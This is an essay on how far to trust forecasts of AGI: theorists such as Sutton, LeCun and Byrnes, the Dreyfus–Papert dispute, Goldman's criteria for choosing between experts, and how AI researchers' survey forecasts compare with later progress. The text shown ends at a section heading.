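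Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* is the best-known argument against trusting theories of the mind. Looking back over seventy years of AI, he found that researchers repeatedly built their understanding of a problem into a program, which helped for a while. Then someone would get better results with a simpler, more general method and much more computing power. In chess, the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. The same thing later happened in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton concluded that researchers should stop building in their ideas about how minds work and concentrate on search and learning, which keep improving as computers get faster.

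People who expect LLMs to become AGI often cite the essay, because LLMs have improved so much with scale. Sutton himself disagrees. LLMs rely on an enormous amount of human writing, and he expects systems that gather their own experience to overtake them, which would be another example of his lesson. The lesson also doesn't count equally against all the theorists. It counts against anyone who wants to write human reasoning into a program by hand, but Byrnes is looking for a general learning algorithm, and Sutton's history gives no reason to think that researchers have already found the last one. The chess program, for example, needed a search method that someone had to invent, as well as fast computers.

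The lesson does favour people who know how performance grows with computing power. Sarma and colleagues note that scaling laws, the formulas that describe this growth, have been fairly regular. Byrnes replies that each learning algorithm has its own scaling curve. Researchers showed in 2020 that transformers, the type of network behind LLMs, improve at a different rate from an older type, so the curve for LLMs may be no help in predicting how well their successor will perform.

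### How claims about AI's limits have fared

Critics have claimed for years that current methods can't do certain things, and some of these claims are now old enough to test. In January 2022, LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that if you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves with it, and that no text explains this. He said that even a future "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. Little more than a year later, ordinary chatbots could correctly say what happens to the object.

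The previous year, AI100's *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021), a report by an expert panel, made the broader and more careful suggestion that deep learning's dominance "may be coming to an end". Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers, and in 2026 all the strongest general-purpose models still depend on it. The panel also expected researchers to combine general methods with hand-coded ones, and this prediction was more accurate. AAAI describes language models that check facts with hand-built tools such as calculators and databases.

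Evidence since March 2025 on the AAAI panel's point about long-term planning is mixed. The best models' time horizon, METR's measure of how long a software task they can complete, grew about fivefold between August 2025 and May 2026. But those tasks come with clear instructions and may need less planning than the panel had in mind. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, which takes more judgement, its staff found none of the results useful.

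In July 2026, LeCun made another testable claim, that LLMs are "completely useless, essentially" for real signals such as video from industrial sensors (French Tech Journal, *LeCun at RAISE*, 2026). He thinks this is why nobody has a household robot or a car that can drive itself anywhere.

The absence of such machines shows that the problem is hard, but not that LLMs contribute nothing to solving it. More than a year earlier, AAAI had described good work on adapting LLMs to produce plans for robots. But writing a plan is different from interpreting a video signal, so that work is evidence against "completely useless" only if LeCun meant robotics as a whole.

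In 2026, Byrnes made the subtler claim that LLMs are good at using concepts from their training data but bad at inventing new ones. In support, he said he thought mathematicians agreed that LLMs had not come up with useful new ways of looking at a subject. This claim is harder to test because people may disagree about whether a solution contains a new concept. If an AI solves a famous problem, Byrnes can reply that it combined existing concepts in a new way.

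These cases show that someone can be wrong about a task without being wrong about a mechanism. LeCun's claim about the table combined a theory, that understanding the physical world requires more than text, with a guess about which questions would expose the problem. The guess was wrong, but the theory could still be right, because a model can answer a question about a table without being able to plan a robot's movements around one. Chollet was in a similar position in December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 scored about 76% on his ARC puzzles, compared with 5% for GPT-4o earlier that year. He called the result a genuine breakthrough but attributed it to a new technique, in which the model works through many possible solutions before answering, rather than to scale alone.

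But each time a theorist has to make this reply, the theory should become less credible. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives a theory a 50% chance of being right. They think current methods have a 30% chance of soon managing a task the theory seemed to rule out if the theory is right, and an 80% chance if it is wrong. One such success should lower their estimate that the theory is right to about 27%, and a second, independent one to about 12%. A theory whose supporters keep picking the wrong tasks is either false or too vague to guide a forecast.

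Successes don't prove that current methods will be enough, either. In June 2026, Byrnes said he regretted once writing that LLMs would plateau. He pointed out that chess programs get stronger every year without coming any closer to taking over the world. He now says that LLMs may keep improving at some things while remaining bad at others that matter more. This states his view better, but it is harder to refute, since no list of things LLMs have learned to do can show that nothing important is missing. That makes his prediction about the billion-dollar company useful, because in it he has named something that would change his mind.

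### How long a new method might take

People often assume that if AGI needs a new method, it must be far off. The blogger Scott Alexander disputes this in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). He uses a rule of thumb called Lindy's law, on which the expected wait for something is about as long as the time that has already passed. If *t* years have gone by since the last breakthrough of a certain size, the chance of still waiting after another *s* years is

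*P* = *t* / (*t* + *s*)

The transformer appeared in 2017, nine years before Alexander wrote. The formula gives an even chance of an equally important advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three, since the chance of no such advance in three years is 9/(9 + 3) = 0.75. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, so an advance of that size has an even chance of arriving within 16 years and a 25% chance within about five. He adds that a new method could spread faster than the transformer did. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but companies spent most of that time scaling up, and they now have the computers.

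The answer depends heavily on which breakthrough one picks. Neural networks date from the 1950s, so if AGI needs an idea as different from neural networks as they were from earlier methods, *t* is about 70 and the 25% point is 23 years away. Alexander thinks AGI is unlikely to need such an idea, because the brain is itself a neural network. Wang, whose system runs on logic, would presumably disagree. The next big advance might also not be the one that AGI needs. Still, the calculation shows that AGI isn't necessarily decades away even if LLMs can't become AGI.

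Byrnes agrees with that much. He guesses that AGI is 5 to 25 years away, though he puts little trust in the figure, and he expects it to arrive with very little warning. He thinks that a human-level system could train on something like a single gaming graphics card, and that getting from the new method's first impressive result to superintelligence will take at most about 30 person-years of research. If so, METR's time horizons and the AI companies' spending would be poor guides to when AGI will arrive, because the important work would be happening in small experiments that few people were watching.

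### Whether a theory makes someone an expert

*AI timelines and theoretical understanding of deep learning*, written when GPT-3 was a leading language model, makes a different case for theory. Its author observes that engineers choose their designs largely by trial and error, and that nobody has a mathematical explanation of why deep learning works so well, whereas physicists have precise theories of electrons and quarks. AI researchers' forecasts may therefore rest, like a layperson's, on watching rapid progress from the outside.

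One commenter replied that if lacking a theory makes experts less trustworthy, having one should make them more trustworthy. But fifty years earlier, symbolic AI researchers understood their programs very well, because they had written the rules themselves, and it would have been a mistake to trust their forecasts of AGI. They were wrong to think that intelligence worked the same way as their programs. Another commenter noted that not knowing why deep learning works also undermines confident claims that it will fail because it lacks some particular ingredient.

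The same problem affects today's theorists. LeCun, Byrnes, Sutton, Chollet, Goertzel and Wang agree that scaling up LLMs won't be enough, but they propose different alternatives, and none of them has yet built a system that outperforms LLMs across a wide range of work. Their theories partly overlap, since several of these researchers want machines that keep learning. But an outsider who trusts only people with a theory still has to choose between theories, and would need much of a specialist's knowledge to choose well.

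Theorists can also have a commercial interest in their theories. Observer reports that AMI Labs has raised $1.03 billion on the premise that the rest of the industry is starting from the wrong place. Byrnes has no such product, and he hopes nobody finds the mechanism he expects until people know how to make it safe. But he has not published a full case for his belief that LLMs will never reach AGI, and he asserts it without argument in *Foom & Doom 1*.

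Even theorists who agree about LLMs can disagree about what will follow. Forlini (2026) reports that Yann LeCun has "zero concerns" about human extinction and calls Amodei "deluded", whereas Byrnes thinks the kind of AI he expects will probably kill everyone.

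## The view that laypeople and outsiders can judge as well

When people with a theory of intelligence disagree this much, outsiders may reasonably ask why they shouldn't judge for themselves. People who think outsiders can judge as well usually mean one of three things: that laypeople forecast AGI as accurately as specialists, that they can assess the arguments about it as well, or that they should have an equal say in what society does about it. People often defend one of these claims and then talk as if they had defended another.

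### Forecasts, arguments and votes

If working on AI doesn't teach anyone when AGI will arrive, laypeople may be able to forecast it as well as specialists can. Tetlock's political experts similarly gained almost nothing from knowing more than an attentive magazine reader. Averaging many laypeople's forecasts would also cancel out some of their mistakes. But Tetlock's undergraduates, who knew less than that reader, did far worse than the experts, so the argument works only for laypeople who follow AI fairly closely. It also assumes that private information inside AI companies makes little difference to the accuracy of forecasts.

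Laypeople have a better claim to assess arguments, because many steps in an argument about AGI have nothing to do with programming. Suppose a researcher says that a new training method will let models pass every law exam, and that law firms will therefore stop hiring. A lawyer can't check whether the method will work that well, but she knows better than the researcher how much of her work resembles an exam. Laypeople have a much weaker claim to assess the technical steps because, as Hardwig argued, a layman who thinks of an objection can't tell whether it is devastating or silly.

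Supporters of an equal say argue that everyone will live with the consequences of AGI, and that people can know how to train a neural network without knowing how much danger is worth accepting for better medicine. Researchers also disagree about what to do. When Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers in a 2023 survey what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, about 35% chose slower progress, 39% chose faster, and 27% chose the current speed. Critics can object that voters who misunderstand AI may choose policies that defeat their own aims, but that is a good reason to inform voters rather than to give researchers extra votes.

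Each of these claims could be true while the others are false. A patient has the right to refuse an operation even if they can't predict how it will go or follow the surgeon's reasoning. A logician who has no better date to offer may still see that a forecaster's conclusion doesn't follow from the evidence. And the average guess of a large crowd may be accurate even if nobody in the crowd could defend it.

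### Dreyfus and the alchemists

The most famous outsider to judge AI was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. The RAND Corporation hired him for the summer of 1964, soon after he finished his doctorate. According to Brey (2001), Dreyfus's brother Stuart worked there, and RAND wanted a philosopher to evaluate the AI research led by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) compared the field to alchemy. Alchemists had got quicksilver out of what looked like dirt, and this early success encouraged them to spend centuries trying to turn lead into gold.

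To Dreyfus, AI seemed to be following the same course. In 1957, Simon predicted that within ten years computers would win the world chess championship and prove an important new theorem. Three years later, a ten-year-old novice beat the chess program Simon had helped write. Researchers had also spent about $16 million of American government money on machine translation, but after quick early progress they were still far from producing good translations.

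Dreyfus's explanation was that the programs of the time worked through separate, unambiguous pieces of information, while people often do not. Someone betting on a horse normally considers its age, jockey and past results, but would also take notice on hearing that the jockey had just had a fight with the owner. A program would have to either check every such fact, and the list has no end, or leave them out and sometimes miss the one that decides the race. Dreyfus concluded that digital computers could handle activities with complete and fairly simple rules, such as checkers, but not activities in which meaning depends on context, such as understanding ordinary language or recognising distorted patterns. He thought those would need an entirely different kind of machine, and the only existing example was the brain.

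Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Dreyfus taught, wrote a furious reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He accused Dreyfus of relying on an anthology of the field's earliest work and of mistaking accidental features of experiments for deep limits. For example, Dreyfus had noticed that an MIT robot took minutes to pick up a block and doubted that such a machine could ever play table tennis. But the researchers had deliberately given the robot a slow electronic eye because this made their programs easier to change. Anyone with interactional expertise in robotics would probably have known that.

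Dreyfus had also written that a checkers program could explore all possibilities as many as twenty moves ahead. The sentence was ambiguous, but another MIT professor took it literally and repeated it. Papert used simple arithmetic to rule out the literal reading. Even if each position allowed only five moves, there would be 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, sequences. A computer that checked one every microsecond would need about three years to choose a single move.

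In 1967, Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play chess against MacHack, a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and Dreyfus lost. A newsletter printed the game beside his remark that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Dreyfus complained that he had been describing the programs of 1965, not making a prediction.

The story grew as people retold it. By 1997, *Newsweek* was reporting that Dreyfus had said no computer would ever beat a ten-year-old. Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)*, traced this to his sentence about the 1960 game. They also checked his later claim that he had always thought computers could, in principle, play world-champion chess. His report implies this but also lists chess among the "uncomputable" games.

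His main criticisms have fared very differently:

| What Dreyfus thought in 1965 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Simon's ten-year forecasts were far too optimistic | A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline |
| AI was stagnating and close to its limit | Within two years, MacHack was playing respectable tournament chess |
| People can't write down rules for the skills they learn from examples | Largely right: today's leading models learn such skills from examples too |
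| Digital computers can't cope with everyday language or varied patterns | Wrong: they now do both |

Dreyfus wrongly assumed that a digital computer could use human know-how only if somebody first put it into rules. Martin and Williams point out that Deep Blue, the 1997 chess computer, could use know-how that nobody had put into rules. As well as searching through possible moves, it stored 700,000 grandmaster games. When a position had come up before, it could look up what the grandmasters had played and how the game had ended. It could therefore draw on skill that they might not have been able to explain. Language models do something similar with human writing, on a far larger scale.

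Dreyfus came close to seeing this possibility. He quoted the engineer Claude Shannon, who suggested building a computer whose individual components "do not carry out simple, easily described functions". This is a fair description of a neural network. But Dreyfus assumed such a machine could not be digital. Engineers later found that ordinary digital computers could simulate one.

Papert's judgement was mixed as well. He complained that Dreyfus never asked whether a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity would do better, which turned out to be an important question. But he also dismissed the idea that intelligence would emerge from machines that organise themselves from random connections, calling its supporters romantics. Neural networks, which start with random weights and adjust them during training, are close to what he dismissed.

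Some philosophers who sympathise with Dreyfus have since changed the objection. *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) accepts that deep learning avoids the problems of explicit rules, but objects that a neural network only calculates what is relevant and doesn't care about it. Schuering and Schmid, in *What Can Computers Do Now?*, similarly find Dreyfus still relevant because AI systems can display moral reasoning without really engaging in it. Papert had warned against shifting the question from what machines can do to whether their inner experience resembles ours. These objections may be right, but they don't support Dreyfus's prediction about what digital computers would be able to do.

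Dreyfus did best on human skill, which his philosophical training had prepared him to think about, and worst on questions that depended on how computers work. His case suggests that outsiders with relevant knowledge of their own can make valuable mechanism judgements, but it gives much less support to laypeople in general. Papert remarked that his Aunt Agatha was as sure as Dreyfus that machines could never be like people, on the grounds that they don't love or make jokes. Her forecast was more accurate than Simon's for the ten years his predictions covered, but people would have learned little about computers from her reasons.

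### When an outsider has become an expert

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who used the histories of flight and fission to argue that hardly anyone can predict when a breakthrough will come, is harder to classify. He is self-taught and has no degree. He has written about AI for more than twenty years, helped found the Singularity Institute, and is probably the best-known advocate of the view that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Admirers regard him as a founder of research on how to make such systems safe. Critics say he has never built a leading AI system and has published little in peer-reviewed journals.

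Goldman offers two definitions of an expert, and neither requires a degree. In the strong sense, experts hold many true beliefs about the main questions in their field and have the skill to answer new ones. In the weak sense, they thoroughly know the existing evidence and arguments, and what leading researchers think of them. An outsider can reach the weak standard by study, and Yudkowsky has a good claim to have done so on arguments about the dangers of AI. Nobody can yet tell whether he meets the strong standard on AGI, because that depends on whether he is largely right. The same is true of Yann LeCun, despite his Turing Award. The two disagree so completely about the danger that at most one of them can be an expert on it in the strong sense.

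Goldman thinks an expert must also have a substantial body of true beliefs, and that being a little less wrong than most people isn't enough. If all forecasts of AGI are poor, even the best forecaster may not be an expert.

A practical test of how well outsiders have studied a field is whether specialists who reject their conclusions accept their description of it. Papert, admittedly a hostile judge, did not accept Dreyfus's. Yudkowsky's record is mixed. He asked the conference panel a question about their own subject that they struggled to answer, but he also misread Rutherford's remark about atomic energy, so readers should check his facts as they would anyone else's.

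### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Most people can't spend twenty years studying AI. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, Goldman asks how novices can choose between experts who contradict each other. He lists five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests and their track records.

The conflicting forecasts of LeCun and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, are a good test. Amodei expected AI to overtake almost all humans by 2026 or 2027, but LeCun says Amodei's "country of geniuses in a data center" won't exist by the end of 2027.

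A layperson could begin with the experts' arguments. LeCun says that models trained on text can't predict the results of actions well enough to plan, while those who share Amodei's view point to how steadily models have improved. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if novices can't find out for themselves whether it is true. That includes claims about whether a language model contains a usable picture of the physical world and about how strongly a rising test score supports a forecast of AGI.

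Novices can still notice how the experts argue. Goldman thinks that if one expert answers every objection and the other repeatedly can't, this is some evidence that the first knows more. But LeCun and Amodei mostly make their cases separately, in interviews and essays, so laypeople seldom see either of them answer the other's best points. When experts do debate, a quick and fluent reply may reflect only practice in public speaking.

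Counting the experts on each side seems more objective. Goldman uses probability theory to show when it works. Let *H* be the claim that LeCun is right, and suppose that two experts, X and Y, both believe it. Their agreement should multiply a novice's odds on *H* by

[P(X believes *H* | *H* is true) / P(X believes *H* | *H* is false)] × [P(Y believes *H* | X does and *H* is true) / P(Y believes *H* | X does and *H* is false)]

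Suppose the novice thinks *H* is 50% likely to be true, and X is twice as likely to believe *H* if it is true than if it is false. X's opinion should raise the novice's estimate to 67%. If Y investigated separately and is also twice as likely to believe *H* if it is true, the estimate rises to 80%. But if Y would agree with X whether or not *H* was true, the estimate stays at 67%, no matter how many more followers like Y there are.

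Coady, in *When experts disagree*, thinks the principle behind this argument is not true in general. One reason to doubt it is that followers may be good at choosing whom to follow, and if they are, their agreement is evidence that X is reliable.

The count of experts also depends on who is included. LeCun could cite the AAAI survey, in which most respondents shared his doubts about scaling. Amodei could find plenty of support among people who work at AI companies or on AI safety. Academics read many of the same papers, and colleagues at a company see the same internal results. Each group therefore has fewer independent opinions than members, and a layperson has no way of finding out how many.

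Credentials don't settle the matter either. LeCun shared his Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who take seriously the possibility that superintelligence will come soon, so either side can cite the award. Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because established experts give them to people who have mastered what those experts consider fundamental. The Turing Award shows that computer scientists admire LeCun's work on neural networks, but no institution can certify that anyone is good at predicting AGI. Credentials can mislead even in established professions. Goldman mentions a critique of mental health professionals that found their expertise doubtful despite their many qualifications.

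Financial interests are often the easiest thing for a novice to investigate. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs that found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations, but only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. If only one of two experts has a reason to mislead, a novice with no other evidence should trust the other. However, Amodei and LeCun both have companies that need investors to believe them. Academics aren't neutral either. Goldman warns that a whole research community may exaggerate its evidence to attract funding, and that novices will have trouble detecting this.

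Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because a statement that novices can't assess when an expert makes it can be easy for them to check later. Most people can't predict whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see. If someone keeps getting such predictions right, a novice who doesn't understand her methods can still infer that she knows something.

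LeCun and Amodei have made few predictions of this kind about AGI. LeCun's claim about the object on a pushed table has already proved wrong, but it concerned only what models could learn from text. Amodei's forecast still has a year to run. People may then disagree about whether the systems that exist amount to a country of geniuses, which would not happen with a predicted eclipse. The result will also prove little about either man's skill, because a question with only two answers is easy to get right by luck. By contrast, Goldman observes that a doctor who picks the right drug out of tens of thousands is unlikely to have guessed.

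A layperson who works through all five sources will probably still not know whom to believe. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes two ways to choose between experts: assessing the issue oneself or assessing the experts' reliability. Goldman and his successors chose to assess the experts, because training normally gives experts a large advantage on the issue itself. That advantage may be fairly small when predicting the date of AGI, so a layperson has more reason than usual to examine at least the non-technical parts of the argument. She also has good reason not to be very confident in either man's answer.

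### What researchers think of people's concerns

Many AI researchers doubt that others understand their field well. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how far "people's concerns about future risks from AI" come from misunderstandings of AI research. Of these, 55% answered "almost entirely" (11%) or "to a large extent" (44%). Another 29% said "somewhat", and 17% chose "not much" or "hardly at all". The question didn't mention the public, but respondents probably had the public in mind.

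This result deserves some weight, because researchers can recognise fears that rest on a technical mistake, such as the belief that a chatbot keeps making plans between conversations. But people can reach a true conclusion through a misunderstanding, so even if the researchers are right about where the concerns come from, the concerns may still be justified.

Many researchers share these worries. In the same survey, 86% thought the spread of false information by AI deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73% thought the same about AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. 70% wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more. Even if members of the public have worse reasons for their worries, the researchers' answers are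 evidence that the worries aren't foolish.

The question also didn't specify which concerns it covered. Someone who fears that a government will use AI to control its citizens may know a great deal about governments without knowing anything about AI research. The survey didn't test what the public understands, either. The researchers gave their impressions of other people's beliefs, and their training doesn't make them experts on public opinion.

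## How well AI researchers have predicted AI progress

AI researchers have made thousands of forecasts about particular tasks, such as writing a school essay or folding laundry, and some of the predicted dates have passed. Most of these forecasts come from surveys that Katja Grace of AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Grace also asked when AI would be able to do everything people can. Nobody can grade those answers yet, but they can be checked for consistency with one another.

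### Two dates for nearly the same event

The 2023 survey was the largest, with 2,778 respondents, or 15% of the people AI Impacts reached. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the team tried to hear from a cross-section of the field by writing to every author it could find from six leading conferences and journals, keeping the invitation vague and paying people $50 to answer. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the results of the 2024 survey, which were not published until 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the 2024 survey had a 10% response rate. People at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies publish less than they used to.

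Respondents forecast when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour would become possible. HLMI is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labour when the same is true for every occupation. Both definitions concern what machines could do, not whether employers would adopt them, and exclude work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service. The table shows the year by which the combined forecast gives each event a 50% chance of happening.

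| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

Jobs consist of tasks, so once machines can do every task (high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI), they should also be able to do every job. Full automation of labour should therefore be possible no later than HLMI. Yet in 2023, researchers' estimates were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation of labour, a gap of 69 years. A journalist could quote either date as what AI researchers expect.

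AI Impacts put the two questions to different people, so no individual had to contradict himself to produce the gap. Grace and colleagues do not know what caused it. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the other question, people had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest job to automate probably leads people to give a later date. AI Impacts' respondents saw a stricter definition of HLMI than the one Sarma and colleagues use in this comparison, which is the ability to do most professions as well as a typical human. That looser definition would make a large gap reasonable, but it can't explain this one.

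Forecasts also depended on how the question was asked. AI Impacts asked a random half of the respondents how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and asked the rest how likely HLMI was within 10, 20 and 40 years. In 2023, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance after 17 years, and the second group's after 34. Because the groups were random, differences in knowledge don't explain the gap. Researchers with a settled view would have given matching answers to both forms of the question. Most respondents probably had no settled view, since only 7.6% said they had given a great deal of thought to when HLMI might arrive.

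Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that the published dates also depend on analysts' judgement. Each respondent supplies three points, such as a 10% chance after 10 years, 50% after 30 and 90% after 80. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to these points and averages everyone's curves. The average can hide a split, since no single date could represent a field in which half were sure that HLMI would come within 20 years and half were sure it would take more than a century.

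### A 13-year shift in 14 months

Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the date for full automation moved 48 years earlier. AI researchers as a group had changed their minds. AI Impacts used both forms of the question in both years, so the wording effect can't explain the shift. It surveyed authors from four more conferences and journals in 2023, but those from the original two gave almost the same HLMI date as the rest.

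Researchers had good reason to revise their forecasts. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March, and a big surprise can justify a big revision. Predictable revisions would be a worse sign. A forecaster who expects to move her date earlier next year should move it now, so a good forecaster's revisions shouldn't keep going in the same direction. The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has moved earlier in each new survey, by 1, 13 and 5 years. Three revisions, one of them tiny, don't prove a bias, but a few more like them would make it hard to deny.

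The lack of movement in forecasts before 2022 looks worse. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, and AI researchers could study it long before most people had heard of a language model. Yet between 2016 and 2022, their predicted date for HLMI moved by only a year, and their date for full automation moved 26 years later. If their training had let them see what was coming, their forecasts should have shifted before ChatGPT made the news, but the big change came when everyone else was also revising their opinion of AI.

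A 2019 survey suggests that the same people's forecasts can also change over time. Zhang, Dreksler, Anderljung and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, found that new respondents gave human-level AI a 50% chance by 2060, much as researchers had in 2016. But those who had also answered in 2016 moved their combined date from 2062 to 2076, so they expected to wait 57 years instead of 46, despite three years of progress. They may have learned that the problem was harder than they had thought, but the new respondents' forecasts showed no similar shift.

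More recent forecasts haven't converged either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in June 2026, experts on the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave a median date of 2050 for AGI. That is eight years later than the HLMI date from the 2024 survey, even though the panel's definition leaves out physical work.

### The 2016 and 2022 forecasts for particular tasks

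In 2016, AI Impacts also asked researchers when AI would be able to do 32 narrower tasks. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compared their median dates with what had happened by 2023. By his count, six tasks had come sooner than researchers expected and six were late. He judged them right that AI would write a good high-school history essay in 2023 and play well enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2019. AI could write simple Python programs five years sooner than they expected. They also expected AI to handle phone banking as well as people by 2022, fold laundry as well as a shop employee by mid-2021 and beat the best humans at the video game Angry Birds by 2020, but none of this had happened by the time Alexander wrote. Only the Angry Birds result fell outside the researchers' 90% range.

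This is an impressive record for forecasts made before modern language models existed, but grading is subjective. Alexander marks transcribing speech in varied accents and recreating a filmed scene from a new angle as done in his first table but as not done in his later ones. Without those two, only four tasks came early. He also seems to have counted as on time three tasks that came six months to a year late.

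The 2022 survey repeated the 32 tasks, and the forecasts were much less accurate. AI had done nine of the tasks by the time Alexander wrote, all sooner than the survey's median dates. It had done some of them before the survey began. The AI Pluribus beat top poker players in 2019, but the 2022 respondents expected this in 2027. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey closed, and Alexander's judges decided that it met five more milestones, which the respondents had expected to take four to ten years.

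The early arrival of all nine tasks is only weak evidence that the forecasts were generally too late. Every median date from 2022 was 2024 or later, so by 2023 a forecast could have proved too late but not yet too early. Armstrong and Sotala's failed predictions had the opposite problem, since they could only be too early. The researchers' ranges are better evidence, because they gave eight of the nine tasks less than a 10% chance of being achieved so soon. If the researchers were well calibrated, about three of the 32 tasks would be achieved that early, and eight already had been. But ChatGPT alone accounted for five of the nine tasks, so the researchers may have made one large mistake about language models rather than eight separate ones.

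AI Impacts' definition of "feasible" makes the 2022 forecasting errors larger. A task counts as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could, if it chose, get AI to do it within a year. ChatGPT did five of the tasks within months of the survey, so they were already feasible when researchers answered, and the correct forecast was zero years.

Under the same definition, some forecasts that looked too early may have been right about what was feasible. Companies have had much stronger reasons to improve chatbots than to win at Angry Birds, so the absence of an Angry Birds champion doesn't show whether a leading laboratory could have built one if it had tried.

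Alexander suspects that many respondents chose a wait that sounded reasonable. The writer Charles Platt had observed that people always seem to put human-level AI about 30 years away. Researchers who always answer "seven years" for a moderately hard task would correctly predict in 2016 that AI would do it in 2023, but in 2022 they would predict 2029 for the same task. Over the six years between the surveys, the median task's expected date moved three years later. It would not have moved if researchers had kept to their original dates, and it would have moved six years if they had always given the same wait. Researchers also did poorly at predicting which tasks AI would do first. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the expected and actual order.

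Short-range forecasts of test scores have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* studied a group of mostly junior AI professionals, half of whom expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Their median forecasts for 2025 were mostly accurate on tests related to AI research. People can forecast a test score a year ahead by extending a trend, which is hard to do for milestones such as folding laundry or writing a novel. Even so, Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, graded forecasts against the 18 months to October 2026 and found that AI experts had generally underestimated the pace of progress.

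### How the 2023 forecasts look now

In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked about 39 tasks, and the combined forecasts gave 33 of them at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. Five can be compared with what AI can do now:

| Task | When researchers gave it a 50% chance | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune an open-source language model so that it scores higher on a chosen test | By 2028 | Feasible |
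| Build a website that takes payments, from a specification | By 2028 | Very probably feasible |
| Find and patch a security flaw in widely used open-source software | By 2033 | Demonstrated in 2025 |
| Match the best human entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | By 2033 | Demonstrated in 2025 |
| Replicate a study from a leading machine-learning conference | After 2033 | Probably feasible for some studies |

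AI has to do all of these without further human help. For the first two tasks, the best evidence is the work that AI companies now delegate to AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that the best systems complete AI research tasks that take experts hours to days, up from seconds in 2023. Fine-tuning an existing model to raise one score is a small job by comparison. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase as of November 2026. This doesn't show that AI could build the payment site alone, because engineers may have directed and corrected the work. A fair test would give the AI a specification and no further help, and would include a security check. But "feasible" only means that at least one leading company could manage this within a year, and it would be surprising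 if none could.

The researchers were about right on these two tasks. They gave AI at least an even chance of doing each by 2028, and it did both at least a year before then.

AI researchers expected the next two milestones to come later than they did. In August 2025, the American defence research agency DARPA held the final of a contest in which AI systems, working without human help, found and patched real flaws in open-source software. Later that year, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems, on which the best human entrant had scored 90. The median date for the Putnam was 2051 in the 2016 survey, about 25 years too late, and 2027 in the 2022 survey, about two years too late.

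The forecast for replicating a study is harder to grade, because some studies take a few hours of programming and others need months of work and thousands of processors. AI systems that can complete tasks of several days can presumably replicate the easier studies. If so, the researchers' date for those was at least seven years too late, but a reasonable judge could require a certain success rate across typical studies before counting the milestone as reached.

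The researchers' biggest mistake was probably about mathematics. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel roughly 20 years before it could produce theorems worth publishing in a top journal or solve a long-standing problem. AI has already proved theorems of that quality, though to meet the survey's definition it would also have to do so routinely and choose the theorems itself.

AI may be able to do some tasks that no one demonstrates. Researchers gave AI at least a 50% chance of being able, by 2028, to produce a new song that experienced listeners couldn't tell from a real one by a particular artist, such as Taylor Swift. A company that demonstrated this would risk a lawsuit, so the researchers could be right without anyone being able to show it.

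None of these five dates looks too early so far, but a forecast of 2028 or 2033 can't be proved too optimistic until that year has passed. Physical tasks are the most likely to show that researchers expected too much. Researchers thought AI would probably be able to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee by 2033, but in 2016 they had expected this by mid-2021.

### Whether specialists forecast better

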